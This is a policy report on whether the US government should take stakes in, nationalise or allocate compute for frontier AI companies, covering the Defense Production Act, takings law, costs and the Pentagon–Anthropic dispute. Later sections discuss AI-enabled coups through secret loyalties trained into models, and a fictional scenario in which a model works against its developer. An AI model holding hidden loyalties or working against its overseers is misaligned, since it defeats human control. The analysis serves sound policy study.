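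When Sanders released the bill, Roll Call (2026) observed that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November elections, so a new version may get more support, though Trump could still veto it.

### National laboratories from failed companies

The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the government wait for OpenAI and Anthropic to fail, then turn them into public laboratories and utilities. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, by contrast, would forbid the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company.

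Schneier and Sanders would give executives and investors no generous payout, and would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. The public laboratories would take no advertising money, train only on properly licensed data, and aim for useful products instead of artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person at every kind of task. Congress would oversee them, as it already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. Schneier and Sanders also expect savings because companies would no longer duplicate each other's huge training runs. They cite public AI laboratories already operating in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore.

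The crash that the plan depends on looked less likely in December than when the essay appeared in August. Anthropic has since listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), and OpenAI was reportedly seeking about $1.4 trillion in a new funding round. Share prices can still collapse, and the plan is more useful as preparation for that than as something to do now. In a crash, the government would be buying when the companies were cheapest and when staff had the most reason to look for other jobs.

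### Why the public might have a claim

Supporters of a public stake argue that the public has already supplied much of what these companies sell, and that a private investor who had done the same would expect to own part of the business. Governments funded a great deal of the university research behind modern AI. The training data came from the books, pictures and computer code of hundreds of millions of people, most of whom received nothing for it. Hindustan Times reports that Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, also counts public infrastructure among these contributions and concludes that the public should share in the returns.

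Taking that return in shares has a practical advantage over taxing profits, because a company that spends all its revenue on chips may report no profit for years while its value keeps rising. The government would gain from its shares during those years, when a profits tax would collect nothing.

There are reasonable objections to the government owning shares. Modern medicines and the internet also depend on public science, and governments collect their return on those mainly through ordinary taxes. The people whose work trained the models live all over the world, but the dividends would go to Americans. Still, if AI companies come to earn much of what workers now earn, taxes on wages will bring in less, and the case for owning shares will be stronger than it was for medicines.

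The proposals would pay out very different amounts. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion. The table applies the 5 per cent annual payout in Senator Sanders's bill to each plan, for a population of about 340 million.

| Public holding | Estimated value | Yearly payment per person |
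|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI, at its March valuation | $42.6 billion | About $6 |
| 5 per cent of six large companies | $800 billion | About $118 |
| 50 per cent of all large AI companies | $7 trillion | About $1,030 |

Even the last figure may be optimistic. It would take $350 billion a year, and the bill says that payments need not force the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund. Companies that are borrowing and raising money to build data centres could hardly do that soon. The summary says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public's dividends would shrink along with the share price.

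All of this supports sharing the money, which doesn't require control. The government could hold non-voting shares, or it could tax AI companies to fund the "digital dividend" that Anthropic has suggested.

The case for government control rests on democratic authority. A few executives now decide whether to train a system that might escape human control, and whether to release one that can find weaknesses in other people's software. The public bears the consequences but has no vote on these decisions. Few people would accept a private company's promise to look after a nuclear weapon responsibly. Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a country can't leave it to oligarchs.

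The companies' leaders have strengthened this argument. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block training runs and releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, also says that many employees at the two companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Anthropic had decided on its own to delay training its next model for six weeks. If such a delay matters to public safety, it is hard to see why a company should choose its length.

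However, Amodei and Altman asked for laws and did not offer to give up ownership. An elected government that can forbid a training run already has authority over the most dangerous decisions, whoever owns the shares. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, opposes even such laws and calls Amodei's plan an attempt to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

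Ownership also lets a government choose what a company builds. A regulator can stop a dangerous model, but it can't easily make a company give up advertising or spend its best researchers' time on a neglected disease. People who mainly fear catastrophe have little reason to want more than a strong veto. The case for ownership is much stronger for those who object to private companies setting the technology's direction, and Schneier and Sanders's plan fits that view best.

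### What the state would have a year later

A takeover might take a year from announcement to completion, which would be fast for a contested purchase of a trillion-dollar company. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so anyone could download a rough equivalent of the model the company had at the announcement about eight months before the government took possession of it.

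The company's unreleased models would be worth more. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. An intelligence agency would want to see such a model before anyone else. The advantage of early access would also fade within months unless the staff kept producing successors.

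Much of what the staff know is tacit knowledge, skills and judgement that nobody has written down. An experienced researcher may recognise early that a training run is going wrong, or remember which failed idea deserves another try. Code and experiment logs record some of this, and a new team could learn from them, but doing so would take time that a frontier company doesn't have.

Anthropic is the best evidence of how much staff can take with them. Its founders left OpenAI, which kept its models and code, and built a rival now worth roughly as much as OpenAI. Their knowledge alone wasn't enough, because they also needed several years and a great deal of investors' money. Still, the same thing could happen to a government that bought OpenAI, because California, where many of the researchers work, doesn't generally enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

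Pay would make this worse under both plans that go beyond a minority stake. Federal civil-service salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, and the best-paid AI researchers earn many times that. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who dislike the lower pay can go elsewhere, even though they cite the talent of these scientists and engineers as a main reason to save the companies. Senator Sanders's bill would leave salaries alone but cut the value of staff shares by about half. For every 1,000 shares a company gave its employees, it would also have to give the fund 1,000, so paying staff in shares would cost the other owners twice as much.

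Defenders of public ownership reply that national laboratories have kept leading scientists for decades without matching private-sector pay. Schneier and Sanders cite the American record in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. That record shows public institutions can do outstanding work, but not how many people they lost to private employers. The comparison with national laboratories also fits Schneier and Sanders's pay proposal badly, because contractors, often universities, run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, and most of the scientists there are not civil servants.

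The laboratories also faced little competition for staff, because physicists who wanted to design nuclear weapons or use a particle accelerator had few or no private employers to choose from. An AI researcher who left a nationalised OpenAI could join Google or Meta and probably have more chips to work with. A government would therefore be more likely to lose staff if it took over one or two companies than if it took over all of them, at least until foreign companies started hiring. It could reduce this risk by keeping pay at private-sector levels or by giving its laboratory more compute than any competitor had.

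Some employees would stay because they believed in the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both had founders who distrusted commercial AI development, and some of their current employees want to stop training new models. A public laboratory with a safety mission might suit those employees better than a listed company does. It would probably have more trouble keeping people who want to build the most powerful system as fast as possible, and a government trying to stay ahead of China would need them too.

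A government may come to depend less on these people. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, which is why Amodei has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used that way. The more of the research a model can do, the more of the company's know-how a government would acquire with the weights. For now, it would also need the people, and would have to persuade them to stay before it announced the purchase.

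## Would either be lawful, and what would it cost?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives an American president some power to direct the use of chips and data centres. His authority over models is much weaker, and he would probably need a new act of Congress to seize either. Compute also looks cheaper at the moment. OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost roughly three times as much as all the AI compute of the five largest American data-centre owners, although this depends on company valuations, which could fall quickly.

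### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War so that the government could get steel and other goods ahead of civilian buyers. Title I gives the president a priority power, which lets him make a company accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. It also gives him an allocation power, which lets him decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, if he considers this necessary for national defence.

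The Pentagon uses the priority power routinely, and The Conference Board notes that nearly all eligible defence contracts include a clause about it. Allocation has been rare since the Cold War, though the government used it in 2020 to keep masks and other medical supplies in the country. Commerce Department regulations allow three kinds of allocation order, all of which would suit computing power. A set-aside could require Microsoft to reserve a tenth of its chips for defence work, a directive could require Amazon to stop serving a particular customer, and an allotment could cap the compute used for a given purpose.

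Chips and data centres easily fit the Act's definitions of "materials", which include components and products, and "facilities", which include buildings and the services that go with them. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find that it is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Advanced chips could plausibly pass this test. The purpose of an order might be a bigger obstacle. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but rationing chips to help universities, or to slow AI down in general, would stretch that definition.

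Models are harder to fit under the Act. The government's lawyers could argue that a model is a product, or that its weights are technical information, which the Act also mentions. If a company already sold the Pentagon access to a model, an order to serve the Pentagon first would be fairly ordinary. An order to hand over the weights would be more unusual, and the company might have grounds to reject it, because the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The priority power also excludes contracts of employment, so the government couldn't use it to make researchers work.

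Forced retraining would be the hardest order to defend. The company could reply that the government is demanding a product that doesn't exist and that nobody can specify properly. jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier company who disclaims any legal expertise, makes this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. A court would struggle to decide whether a company had removed a model's refusals while keeping its intelligence intact, whereas it could easily tell whether Amazon had provided 10,000 chips for ninety days. Retraining also raises a free-speech question. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that the people who design an AI system have a right of expression in its design. Moving chips from one customer to another would rarely raise that question, unless the government was punishing the first customer for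 its opinions.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed for part of October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of a stopgap spending law, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he invoked the Act on 22 October to support oil production. The Act therefore appears to have been still in force in early December, days before it was due to expire. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would either pass a large year-end package or extend expiring programmes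 for another few months.

A longer renewal might weaken the president's power over compute. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act by five years but limit the use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit a president's control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. That might cover a crisis, but it would not support a permanent system for allocating chips.

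### Seizure and the steel mills

The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. By then the Supreme Court had ruled on whether a president could seize an industry without authorization from Congress.

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's authority must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but gave a more flexible account, which later courts have often followed. He thought a president's power was strongest with Congress's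 authorisation, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest against Congress's will. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

On Jackson's account, the president would have strong legal authority to allocate chips under Title I, but weak authority to seize Amazon's data centres, or OpenAI itself, by executive order. The companies could point out that Congress once granted a general power to requisition and then let it lapse. The government could reply that Congress has never considered the seizure of AI companies, but Truman lost even though he could cite a war and a looming steel shortage.

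An older power, still in the selective service law, lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces' exclusive use. If a company refuses, the president can take over its plant in return for fair payment. A president might use this power against a factory that makes servers. It would be hard to apply to a data centre, which produces computation, and harder still to apply to a company whose models mostly serve civilians.

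Congress could remove the *Youngstown* problem by authorising a seizure. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would still require the seizure to be for public use and with just compensation. National security would almost certainly count as public use, since the Supreme Court accepted economic development in *Kelo v. New London* (2005). Just compensation normally means fair market value, and the owner can claim it after the government has taken possession.

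Compensation for chips is fairly simple. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that the government must pay for movable goods it takes as well as land, and chips have market prices. Compensation for weights is harder to settle because the government could take a copy and leave the company with the original. The nearest precedent, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), treated trade secrets as property whose value lies in keeping others out. A company could argue that a government copy destroys that exclusivity, but if officials kept the copy secret and used it only for defence, the provable loss might be small. Frontier weights have no market price on their own, so the two sides' valuations could differ by billions of dollars.

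The Takings Clause is also relevant to the plans for public shareholdings. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the law professor Ilya Somin, who regards Senator Sanders's proposed share tax as, in effect, confiscation. The bill's supporters can answer that courts rarely treat taxes as takings, though there is no close precedent for a tax of half a company's shares. A voluntary stake would mostly avoid this problem, but Huddleston and DeHaven question how voluntary a deal can be when the government also regulates the company and buys from it. They also note that the administration's existing stakes have no clear government-wide basis in statute.

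### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The only real test of government power over a frontier model so far began as a contract dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. The department also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms, as jhallard recounts. Anthropic refused on 26 February.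 The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the designation was reportedly the first of an American company. It was also hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have required the government to argue that Claude was essential to national defence rather than a danger to it.

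The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, a federal district court set aside one designation on 27 August. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the statute behind it defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court held that that definition didn't cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

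The other designation rested on a 2018 procurement security law, whose broader definition of supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, first refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, reasoning that Anthropic's losses would be mainly financial. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its restrictions does not pose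 the kind of risk the law covers.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They warned that no company could promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon could blacklist companies over any safeguard it disliked, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels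 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may, as a customer, stop buying a model because of the limits its maker trained into it, and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic kept its weights, its terms and its civilian business, and the ruling does not bar it from other federal agencies. Because the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, no court has decided whether the government can use the Act to change a company's terms or force it to retrain a model. The Pentagon also lost access to technology it still wanted. The former officials' brief mentions the department's continuing interest in Mythos.

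A threat to Anthropic's compute would have been more serious. Amazon and Google supply much of it, and both are Pentagon contractors. An order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic could have cut off the chips that run Claude. The California ruling suggests that courts would closely examine the motive for such an order, but the company might lose its computing power before they decided.

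### The price of each

Anthropic and OpenAI would together be worth about $2.9 trillion, based on Anthropic's value when it listed its shares and the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in the autumn. Using OpenAI's March valuation instead would lower the total to about $2.4 trillion. Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price, and a 30 per cent premium would raise the higher figure to nearly $3.8 trillion. These figures exclude the laboratories at Google, Meta and xAI.

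No one publishes a price for American AI compute, so this is a rough estimate. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 were 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working capacity, so the world had about 14 million. If capacity doubles every seven months, the total would be around 42 million by early December 2026. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still own 71 per cent, they have about 30 million, some of them abroad. This estimate assumes that each costs $30,000 to replace, including its share of the servers, network and building.

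30 million × $30,000 = $900 billion

Half of that capacity would cost $450 billion, but these estimates are very loose. With the ends of OpenAI's range and a unit cost of $20,000 to $40,000, the full capacity could cost less than $500 billion or more than $1.4 trillion. Even the highest figure is about half the price of the two companies.

| What the government pays for | Rough cost in December 2026 |
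|---|---|
| All of OpenAI and Anthropic, without a premium | $2.9 trillion |
| 51 per cent of each | $1.5 trillion |
| All AI compute of the five largest American owners | $900 billion |
| Half of that compute | $450 billion |
| Renting a tenth of it for a year | $50 billion |
| An agency to license and allocate compute | Probably hundreds of millions a year |

Owners of data centres could argue that replacement cost is too low a measure of compensation. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a fully occupied H100 earns about $17,500 a year, before running costs, and repays its $30,000 price in less than two years. A court that valued a data centre by its expected income could therefore award much more than it cost to build.

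The government would also face large costs after the purchase. Suppose it bought half of the five companies' compute for $450 billion, and two-thirds of that went on chips and servers that last five years. It would lose $60 billion a year to depreciation. Electricity would add up to $13 billion a year, at 1.25 kilowatts per H100 equivalent and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, though newer chips need less power for the same work. Keeping the same share of world capacity as it grows would cost far more. World capacity more than triples in a year at the current rate, so the government would have to add the equivalent of about 34 million H100s to its original 15 million. At $30,000 each, these would cost about $1 trillion in the first year. Falling prices would reduce the bill, but it could still exceed the original purchase price.

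The companies' models lose value within months, so most of the $2.9 trillion is for profits that investors expect the companies to make later. A government that wanted to end advertising, give access away or slow development down would pay for those profits and then give up many of them. It would also have to pay the companies' rent for computing power. Borrowing $2.9 trillion at 4.5 per cent would cost about $130 billion a year in interest, compared with $20 billion for half of the five owners' compute. Customer revenue would offset some of the cost in either case.

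Allocating compute without owning it is far cheaper. If the government rented a tenth of the five companies' capacity at $2 an hour, it would pay about $50 billion a year. If it ordered them to reserve that tenth for hospitals or power companies that paid for it themselves, the Treasury would pay for little beyond the agency. The government couldn't use the Defense Production Act to force the rent down, because the Act forbids price controls unless Congress approves them separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that this provision is one of the few that never expire.

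Displaced customers might still sue. The Act protects a cloud company that breaks a contract to obey an order, so a customer such as OpenAI would have to seek compensation from the government. Two old Supreme Court cases on similar claims reached different results. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel maker's output during the First World War. A customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel got nothing, because the court saw its loss as a side effect. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had requisitioned a power company's electricity, which deprived a paper mill of water. The mill won because the government had taken water that the mill had a legal right to draw.

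A customer that had leased a whole data centre, as Anthropic has with Colossus 1, would resemble the paper mill. One that had bought chip-hours from a large shared pool would be closer to the steel buyer and would probably recover nothing. A government trying to limit its costs would therefore take capacity first from the shared pools, where many of the smaller customers are. The cloud companies could also bring claims, but they would probably struggle to show a taking if they still owned the chips and received a market rent.

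### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, Parliament can nationalise a company by passing an ordinary law, and no domestic court can strike that law down. It can also give ministers control without ownership, as it did in April 2025, when it took one day to pass an act that let them direct how British Steel used its plant. The same approach would work for data centres in Britain. In an emergency, ministers can requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but their regulations lapse after 30 days unless they make new ones. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block or set conditions on takeovers of AI and computing-hardware companies, but not take over the companies themselves. Compensation could be lower than in the United States, because the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't always require full market value for a nationalised business.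 Britain could take over Google DeepMind's London offices, but Google could keep the model weights on servers elsewhere.

The European Union leaves ownership to its member states, and its own powers are closer to regulation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can restrict it or have it withdrawn from the European market. Under the Chips Act of 2023, it can make some chip makers put critical orders first during a declared shortage, but this power does not cover rented computing capacity. Member states can go further. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker, though it suspended the order within two months. Neither the Commission nor a member state could make an American company hand over model weights kept in the United States.

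China's leaders have the broadest powers over both compute and frontier models. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation, after a formal mobilisation, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist intelligence work. State-backed investors also hold shares of about 1 per cent in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, with the right to a board seat. Officials often get their way without a formal order. In 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. A company that objected could not expect an independent court to overrule the Communist Party's leadership, so the main limit on what the state can take is its own interest in keeping these companies productive.

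## Which would concentrate power more?

Merging the frontier companies into one state project would concentrate power more than having the state allocate their compute. A merger would give one organisation, under one president, the only frontier models in the country. Under allocation, the companies would survive, but one agency would decide which of them could keep competing. That would still give the government more power than buying a single company and leaving the rest alone, so the comparison depends partly on how much of the industry each policy covers.

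### One project and one president

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, makes the fullest case against a merger. It compares a future in which several Western organisations try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with one in which a single centralised project does, and argues that the single project would concentrate power in three ways.

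A merger would give the project its competitors' resources, but it would also remove the outsiders best able to catch it misbehaving. A researcher at OpenAI can spot a dubious safety claim from Anthropic and has a commercial reason to point it out. A merger would remove that reason by giving both companies' staff the same employer. Competition also gives each company some reason to prove that its models serve their users and not just the developer.

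The public would probably get less access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and cheaply, while a monopoly doesn't. Hadshar and Davidson mainly have in mind future systems that could let people improve their lives on an unprecedented scale, rather than chatbots. If the project kept such systems to itself, everyone else would lose power relative to it.

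The project would also be closer to the president. Any government will work with its frontier developers, but a president has limited time and can supervise one project far more closely than five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the state would become less independent of each other. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because it was a separate company with other customers. If the director of a federal project refused, the president could replace the director.

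Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but they are very unsure. They can't tell whether it would ease or worsen the race with China. They think a single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, but thieves would have more reason to try, so the risk of theft might not fall. They are more confident that how well a project is designed would make a big difference, and they think this matters more than whether there is one project or several.

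Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends heavily on how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate, and they doubt that a merger would reduce it much. Someone who put the risk at 50 per cent and expected a single project to halve it could reasonably accept a lot of concentrated power in return. Hadshar and Davidson admit they haven't modelled this trade-off.

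A government could try to keep a single project in check by limiting it to the main training run and safety tests. It could require the project to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. It could also bar the project from lobbying, advertising and investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson argue that these limits would be easier to abandon than competition is to escape, because a state monopoly that stopped selling its best model would not lose customers to rivals, as a private company would. They had seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power.

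Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralise but proposes more detailed rules. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to approve or refuse new training runs, internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and staff would have a protected way to dissent. These measures would make quiet abuse harder but wouldn't fully answer the objection, because the board would still need Congress and the courts to enforce its decisions against a president who controlled the project.

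### Coups that need fewer people

Supporters of a state project could reply that elected governments already control nuclear weapons without becoming dictatorships. But nuclear weapons can't police a city or run a tax office, and a leader trying to seize a country needs people to do both. A summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, but sufficiently capable AI could replace them.

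In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways AI could help a small group take over, even in an established democracy. Leaders might replace human staff with AI loyal only to them. Someone might train a secret loyalty into a model, where it would be hard to detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

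A merger would make exclusive access much easier, because no other organisation in the country would have comparable models. It would also leave fewer independent experts who could find a secret loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and a government that had merged all its suppliers couldn't do that.

State control of compute would help plotters less directly. Officials who allocate chips can't train a hidden loyalty into a model they don't have. But they could demand private access to a company's best model in return for chips, and the company would find it hard to refuse.

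This argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and nobody has yet attempted a coup using such AI. Even so, it counts against a merger, because safeguards would have to be in place before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

### One agency over five companies

Hadshar and Davidson don't discuss nationalising compute. But one way they suggest to keep several projects safe is to require a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. That body would have much the same power as an agency that licensed or allocated compute, and it could abuse that power in some of the same ways a single project could.

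An allocation agency could punish a company by cutting its share of chips, or reward a friendly one by raising it. It might not have to do either very often, because if one company lost a fifth of its compute soon after its chief executive criticised the president, other chief executives would be more reluctant to do the same.

The California ruling that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism suggests this fear is realistic. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* says the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the company was officially a supply-chain risk, so at least part of the government seems not to have treated the risk as a reason to avoid the product.

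Central control of compute is meant to restrain companies, but Sastry and colleagues warn that corporations may try to use the state's authority for their own ends. They add that centralised power has a history of suppressing dissent, entrenching inequality and producing poor economic decisions.

Allocation could change the industry. Suppose, for example, that five companies hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a country's frontier compute. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares.

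30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and this industry is already well above that. A full merger would raise the index to 10,000, its maximum. The table compares a full merger with several things an allocation agency might do.

| Arrangement | Shares of compute (per cent) | Index | Who could cut off every developer? |
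|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent companies | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 | No single body |
| All five merged into a state project | 100 | 10,000 | The government |
| Agency moves the three smallest shares to the leader | 75, 25 | 6,250 | The agency |
| Agency takes 5 points from the second company and gives them to the smallest | 30, 20, 20, 15, 15 | 2,150 | The agency |
| Agency gives all five equal shares | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 | The agency |

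The index measures how much compute each company has, but not who can take it away. In the bottom three rows it varies from 2,000 to 6,250, although the agency has a veto over every developer in all three. This can make the index misleading. In the fourth row, the second-largest company has lost a fifth of its compute, perhaps as punishment, but the index has fallen by 100 because the shares are more even.

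The index is an equally poor guide to public ownership. If the government bought only the largest company, the index would stay at 2,250 and the state would control 30 per cent of the compute. Senator Sanders's bill would also leave it at 2,250 if it covered all five companies, although the public fund would hold half the votes in each.

A veto over training is still weaker than ownership of the models. An agency that controls chips can stop a company from training a model, but can get it to build a particular one only through threats. An owner can give instructions directly, including on how a model should answer political questions.

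Government ownership of models would also expose more of people's private lives to the state. A compute regulator would learn which customers used a lot of computing power, and perhaps roughly what for. A government that ran ChatGPT would hold its users' questions, including those about their health, marriages and politics. Privacy law could restrict who read them, but the government would have to enforce that law against itself.

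### Limits on the agency

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards for compute governance. They would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, protect privacy through technical means, and use compute controls only against harms serious enough to justify prevention. They would also review the rules at least once a year and put legal limits on the regulator.

The exemption for small-scale computing would protect ordinary people well. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so an agency could control frontier training without regulating anyone's laptop or phone. Better hardware might eventually let operators of large data centres prove that a job had followed the rules without revealing anything else about it.

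Those measures would do little for a frontier company that had fallen out with the president. The company would depend on legal limits on the agency, which Sastry and colleagues would like Congress to write into statute where possible. The law could restrict which controls the agency used, which companies it covered and what information it demanded. The agency would have to consult the public before making rules and publish reports on its work, while inspectors general, whistleblowers and the courts watched for abuse.

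Courts may be too slow to help. Almost six months passed between the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic and the California ruling that set part of it aside. A frontier company that lost its chips for that long could fall behind models that anyone can download for free. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to follow a published formula and forbidding it to cut one company's share until a judge had heard the case. Congress could also cap each developer's share at, for example, 35 per cent, which would keep the index in the example from ever exceeding 3,350. These safeguards would slow the agency's response in an emergency.

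Another possibility is to split the veto, so that several parties have to agree before a risky training run goes ahead. That would reduce any one official's power, but each party would need details of the run, some of them trade secrets, and could use its vote to block useful work.

Even imperfect safeguards would probably work better on an allocation agency than on a single project, because independent companies would still exist to invoke them. Anthropic had the lawyers, money and technical knowledge to take the Pentagon to court. If the labs were merged into one project, the people most likely to complain would be its own employees.

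### From allocating chips to choosing a winner

A government that controlled compute could also gain control of models without passing a law that mentioned them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if a president used the Defense Production Act to monopolise large-scale compute for a government project, this might create a "de-facto ban" on frontier training anywhere else. The companies would still belong to their shareholders. She adds that this use of the Act is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

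If the government left a company with a tenth of its chips, a training run that used to take 90 days would take 900, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. The company's best researchers would probably have left long before then to work wherever the chips had gone.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes such a transfer. A company called OpenBrain leads the race with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. In August 2027 the White House makes contingency plans to take other American companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. Three months later, in one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain has lost time dealing with a model that was working against it, and a Chinese rival is catching up. So the president shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies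 and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has 50 per cent of the world's total.

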